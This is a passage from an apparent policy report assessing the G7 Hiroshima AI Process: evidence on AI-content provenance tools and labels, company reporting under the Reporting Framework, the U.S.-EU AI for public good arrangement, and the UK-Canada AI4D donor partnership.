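In later papers the group supposed that reliable detectors already existed and asked who would use them. It concluded that some organisations would do so out of self-interest and others might need new rules. A news agency might check every picture to protect its reputation, for instance, while the operator of a website that earns money from each click might prefer not to know. The question is useful for lawmakers, but the G7 ministers' hope concerned whether the tools are reliable, which these papers took as given.

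The evidence on labels is similar. Cortés and colleagues list countries that now require them. Brazil's electoral court, for example, banned deepfakes from political campaigns in 2024 and ordered campaigns to label all other AI-generated content, with penalties that include disqualifying a candidate. The SAFE report describes the rule and the penalties but does not measure how many campaigns complied or whether voters noticed or understood the labels.

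The OECD or UNESCO may have tested provenance tools or labels in work unconnected with the Tokyo centre. If so, the centre's reports on its projects and on GPAI's plenary meetings do not mention it.

### What companies report about their own tools

The Hiroshima AI Process's best information on provenance is in companies' answers to the Reporting Framework. Under the code of conduct, developers should use provenance mechanisms, so the questionnaire covers them. From the first round of answers, the OECD found that few firms other than the large ones use them.

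Participation is voluntary, and companies with little to report have less reason to take part, so the submitted reports may make the industry look better than it is. Cortés and colleagues write that "almost all" organisations developing advanced AI submitted reports, but they do not give a number or say which organisations they counted.

Even complete and honest answers would not be an evaluation, because a company can describe what it has built without knowing how well it works for the public. Suppose people post a million pictures a day on a social network, and 100,000 of them are AI-generated. Of these, 60,000 come from generators that add a watermark. The network's detector finds 95% of the watermarks and wrongly flags 1% of the 900,000 real photographs.

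The detector would then flag 57,000 AI-generated pictures and miss about 43,000, most of which never had a watermark. It would also put an AI label on 9,000 real photographs, so about one label in seven would be wrong. Each company with a watermark could truthfully report that it marks every picture it generates, but these figures would not appear in any of the companies' reports. To find them, someone would have to collect pictures of known origin, post them, and count the results. Someone would also have to ask users, in a separate study, what they thought the labels meant.

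The reports are still valuable. They show which companies use which tools, which an evaluator would need to know before deciding what to test. If companies answer the same questions every few years, readers can also see whether the tools are spreading. Outsiders can check public answers. If a company reports that it watermarks all its images, for example, a researcher can generate a few hundred, crop and compress them as a social network would, and count how many still have watermarks.

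## Partnerships on AI for the public good and development

The two initiatives that the G7 ministers listed in paragraph 8 fared differently after December 2023. American and European scientists had chosen joint projects by early 2024, but they do not appear to have published a joint model or dataset, and the work seems to have lapsed in 2025. The donor partnership lost its American member, USAID, when the US government closed the aid agency that year. British and Canadian money has kept the partnership going, and it now covers parts of Asia as well as Africa.

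### The U.S.-EU arrangement

The US State Department and DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, signed the arrangement on 27 January 2023, ten months before the ministers listed it. The signing took place by video link between Washington and Brussels, where Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, signed for the Commission, according to the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023). The arrangement covers five fields: extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, electricity grids, and agriculture. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) describes the approach as a "joint development model" with integrated research. Neither side mentioned a budget in its announcement.

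The main technical idea was to share models without moving the data. Insurance Journal (2023) quoted a US official on "building joint models (while) leaving data where it is". Caribbean News Now's *US and EU announced agreement to accelerate use of AI* instead suggests that American and European grid data would all go into a common model. Both descriptions could be right if the researchers used federated learning, one of the methods that the German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* associates with the arrangement.

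In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. Suppose grid operators in Texas and Spain want to predict how much electricity demand rises on hot days. The Texan copy learns from three million records that demand rises by 2.0% per degree, and the Spanish copy learns from one million that it rises by 1.2%. The server can weight the two results by the number of records:

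(3 × 2.0% + 1 × 1.2%) ÷ 4 = 1.8%

Both operators then continue training from the combined model without seeing each other's records. A real model has far more than one number to combine. In this example, 1.8% is too high for Spain, so the operators would need to adjust the shared model to local conditions. This method also does not guarantee privacy, because people can sometimes identify individuals by linking datasets or studying patterns of behaviour, according to the German Marshall Fund essay.

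The two sides started with a simpler step, sharing official AI research on subjects such as climate and health, according to Research Professional News' *Sharing of research on areas including climate and health*. By April 2024, joint working groups of US science agencies and Commission departments had set milestones for extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction, which was not among the original five fields. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) mentions only "constructive progress" in health and agriculture. Science|Business reported that the teams had spent over 100 hours in scientific meetings in the previous six months. That is about four hours a week across all the fields, enough to plan research but not to do much of it.

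#### The cyclone project

The best-documented joint project concerns tropical cyclones in the Caribbean. It is one of two use cases that the partners chose in early 2024, according to a working page of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's *Enhancing Tropical Cyclone Forecasting in the Caribbean* sets out a plan for the centre to work with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, through the EU's Destination Earth programme. Destination Earth is building a digital twin of the planet, a detailed computer model for monitoring the environment and simulating how it might change.

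The agenda for a meeting on 21 March 2024 included ways to exchange data. The notes from ECMWF (2024) list a NOAA collection of satellite and environmental data on cyclones, which NOAA already offered to the public through Amazon's cloud service. European researchers could therefore have used it without the arrangement. The partners held a technical meeting on 14 August, for which ECMWF (2024) lists presentations on how Destination Earth had performed for Hurricane Beryl and on both sides' AI weather models. The project page still has the placeholder "To come summer 2024" under data exchange.

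Such meetings can be useful even if the partners publish no joint product, because each side can learn where the other's forecasts go wrong. The partners could measure the benefit by comparing forecasts of a storm's path made with and without the shared data. No such comparison has been found, and the August meeting is the most recent dated evidence of joint work.

The other groups' work is less well documented. Verdict (2024) describes work on digital replicas of towns, which would help planners predict how construction projects affect the environment. Participants at a workshop on digital twins for climate adaptation discussed data, computing power and shared software, and agreed they needed a "community of practice", according to Digital Watch's *EU-US workshop explores AI and Digital Twins for climate change adaptation*.

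#### After the change of US administration

The arrangement depended on political support from the Trade and Technology Council, where senior American and European officials met to coordinate policy. The council held six ministerial meetings, the first in 2021 and the last in April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024). By May 2025, four months into Donald Trump's second term, the French think tank Institut Montaigne considered the council "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite ‘Dormant’ TTC* (2025).

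Neither side appears to have formally ended the arrangement, but the German Marshall Fund essay urges policymakers to consider "reviving" its work, which suggests that the work had stopped. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) is somewhat more positive about transatlantic institutions in general, finding them underused but reasonably good at supporting research collaboration. Some cooperation has moved to other subjects. In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and secure supply chains (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

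The European Commission has continued much of the same research alone. Its AI for Public Good programme covers energy, health, the environment, emergency response and reconstruction. Of the original five fields, only agriculture is missing. *Tekoälyä yleiseen etuun*, a Finnish version of the Commission's fact page from March 2025, includes digital replicas of tropical cyclones but does not mention an American partner. The Commission's *AI for Public Good* (2025), a call for bids to develop AI for cancer scans, electricity grids and rebuilding after disasters, does not mention one either.

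This European work reaches beyond the G7. In eolas Magazine's *AI for public good*, Martin Bailey, who heads the responsible unit at the Commission, describes models for detecting breast and prostate cancer in developing countries and a digital twin for rebuilding Ukraine. Officials could use the twin to assess damage to a building, estimate the cost of repairs and check whether a contractor's spending matches the estimate. Bailey does not credit the G7 and says the project began because the Ukrainian government asked for help, fearing that large construction firms would profit from poor work.

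### The donor partnership

The UK government announced the donor partnership on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, one month before the G7 ministers listed it. Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners joined the UK in a five-year plan worth £80 million, or about 130 million Canadian dollars. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) puts the British contribution at £38 million and quotes a USAID official supporting the plan, but gives no sum for the United States.

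The largest known part is AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) runs with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). IDRC is a public body that funds research in lower-income countries. It started AI4D Africa with Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in 2020, so the partnership's launch in 2023 partly expanded older work. The table shows the main commitments that IDRC and AI4D have published.

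| Year | Commitment | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CAD20 million for AI4D Africa | IDRC and Sida |
| 2023 | Nearly CAD70 million for a new phase of AI4D | FCDO and IDRC, with CAD11.2 million from IDRC |
| 2024 | CAD41.6 million to expand into the Indo-Pacific | CAD34.7 million from the UK and CAD6.9 million from IDRC |
| 2025 | CAD1.5 million for computing power | IDRC |

The figure for 2023 comes from IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023). AI4D gives £38 million as the value of the whole British and Canadian programme, but the UK government presented it as the British share alone. Depending on which is right, the Gates Foundation, USAID and any other funders would account for between CAD50 million and CAD60 million of the original CAD130 million.

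The UK set some measurable goals, including creating or expanding at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities and helping at least ten countries write sound rules for AI. The FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* reports that the programme has supported laboratories across Africa, helped local innovators in more than 35 countries and contributed to national AI strategies. It does not give the number of laboratories or the number of countries that have adopted rules with the programme's help, so it is hard to tell whether the partners have met either goal.

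#### One project: the Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares how countries promote the responsible use of AI. IDRC began developing it with Canada's foreign ministry in 2022, as a CAD3 million project. The first edition came out in 2024 with support from USAID and contains data from 138 countries. If the whole budget went into that edition, it cost about CAD22,000 per country.

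The index is meant to give governments and civil society evidence they can use. An official drafting an AI law could look for countries with similar resources that have already passed one. A campaign group could use the same comparison to argue that its own government is falling behind. But a country can have a good law that nobody enforces, so users would still need to find out what happens in practice. The index also cannot show whether AI4D caused a country to adopt a law, even though better regulation is one of the programme's goals.

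The Canadians started the project the year before the Hiroshima AI Process began, and AI4D absorbed it in 2023. The first edition appeared after the G7 ministers' statement, but that timing does not show that the statement helped to produce it.

#### The loss of USAID and what continues

An older AI4D brochure lists USAID as a core funder alongside the FCDO, IDRC and Sida. AI4D's current page lists only the other three as funders of the present phase and mentions USAID only for its help with the index. USAID's closure therefore seems to have ended American participation, and there is no sign that another US agency took over.

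The amount of money lost is unknown because the United States never published a figure for its share. The damage to AI4D was probably limited, since its largest published commitments came from the UK and Canada. Those commitments for 2023 and 2024 total about CAD111 million. IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025), published the year USAID was closing, gives a similar figure of CAD110 million for IDRC's partnership with the FCDO. However, USAID may have intended to fund separate projects, which would have been harder to replace.

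The British and Canadian work was still growing in 2026. The FCDO has announced an AI for Development Science Breakthroughs programme for weather forecasting, crop engineering and drug discovery, three fields close to those in the U.S.-EU arrangement. It has also joined IDRC and the charity Community Jameel in a £2.75 million project to test which AI tools improve lives in Africa and Asia, according to The London Weekly's *UK launches new AI initiatives to support Africa's development at G20 Summit*. Two research organisations, J-PAL and IDinsight, will carry out the tests. The project could provide better evidence than counts of laboratories or countries, because a tool can spread widely without helping its users.

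### Did the G7 list make a difference?

The simplest reading of paragraph 8 is that the G7 ministers relabelled existing work, since both initiatives had their partners and aims before December 2023. A more generous reading is that listing the initiatives helped open them to what the ministers called "partners beyond G7". New partners would support this reading only if they joined because of the statement.

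Several partners from outside the G7 have taken part. Sweden began funding AI4D Africa in 2020. The older AI4D brochure, which is undated, lists Australia as a member of the AI4D Funders Collaborative, a group of donors that coordinates spending. Australia's interest may be connected with the programme's expansion into the Indo-Pacific in 2024. The development ministry of Germany, a G7 member, also belongs to the group, and AI4D dates its participation to 2023.

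Both initiatives also aimed to reach other countries before the list was written, so paragraph 8 described what they were already trying to do. In January 2023 the Commission was already planning to share findings from the U.S.-EU arrangement with partners that lacked the necessary capabilities. The donor partnership was set up to support African countries.

The April 2024 statement from the White House and the EU is the best evidence of whether the G7 link mattered to the people involved. In its section on AI, the two sides encouraged companies to apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. A few paragraphs later, they reported on the U.S.-EU research and the donor partnership without connecting either to the Hiroshima AI Process. AI4D's timeline and the FCDO's account of the programme do not mention the G7.

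The ministers' list may still have helped in ways that leave no public record, but the evidence favours the first reading. Being on the list did not keep the U.S.-EU joint research going once the political relationship changed.

### Projects of the later presidencies

Italy's 2024 presidency added two projects that the ministers had not named in December 2023. One was a toolkit on AI in the public sector, which the OECD and UNESCO prepared to help governments use AI in their own work. It could reasonably count as project-based cooperation, since both organisations were among the partners named in the framework. However, the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* omits the toolkit from its account of how G7 members advanced the Hiroshima outcomes that year, which focuses on the Reporting Framework, the questionnaire for AI companies.

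The other was the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy created with the United Nations Development Programme to support AI in Africa. It is closer to paragraph 8 because it aims to share the benefits of AI with countries outside the G7. Arab News' *G-7 ministers vow to promote Hiroshima AI process* (2024) reported that G7 ministers had promised in March 2024 to support developing economies, amid concern that AI would widen the digital divide. This concern and Italy's own interest in Africa could explain the hub even without the 2023 text. The OECD's account does not include the hub among the Hiroshima outcomes.

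Canada's presidency in 2025 provides the clearest connection with an initiative on the original list. IDRC announced the CAD1.5 million for computing power as part of G7 measures, and G7 leaders said they intended to expand the AI Funders Collaborative. The money is new but amounts to less than 2% of the value of AI4D. It would go towards access to graphics processors, data centres and cloud services. IDRC credits the G7's "AI for Prosperity" agenda of that year and does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. The leaders also announced the GovAI Grand Challenge, a competition for AI tools that governments can use, which is separate from the Global Challenge on trust.

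No joint project is known to have begun under France's 2026 G7 presidency. The known follow-up to the Hiroshima AI Process that year is the revised Reporting Framework.

The term "project-based cooperation" seems to have largely disappeared from G7 statements after 2023. It does not appear in the OECD's account of the 2024 declarations, Arab News' report on the March 2024 ministers' meeting or IDRC's account of the 2025 summit. These are summaries, so the full communiqués may still contain it, and its status in 2026 is unclear. The ministers had planned to continue this cooperation under Italy's 2024 presidency, but the OECD's summary of that year covers only the part of the work plan that concerned the code of conduct.
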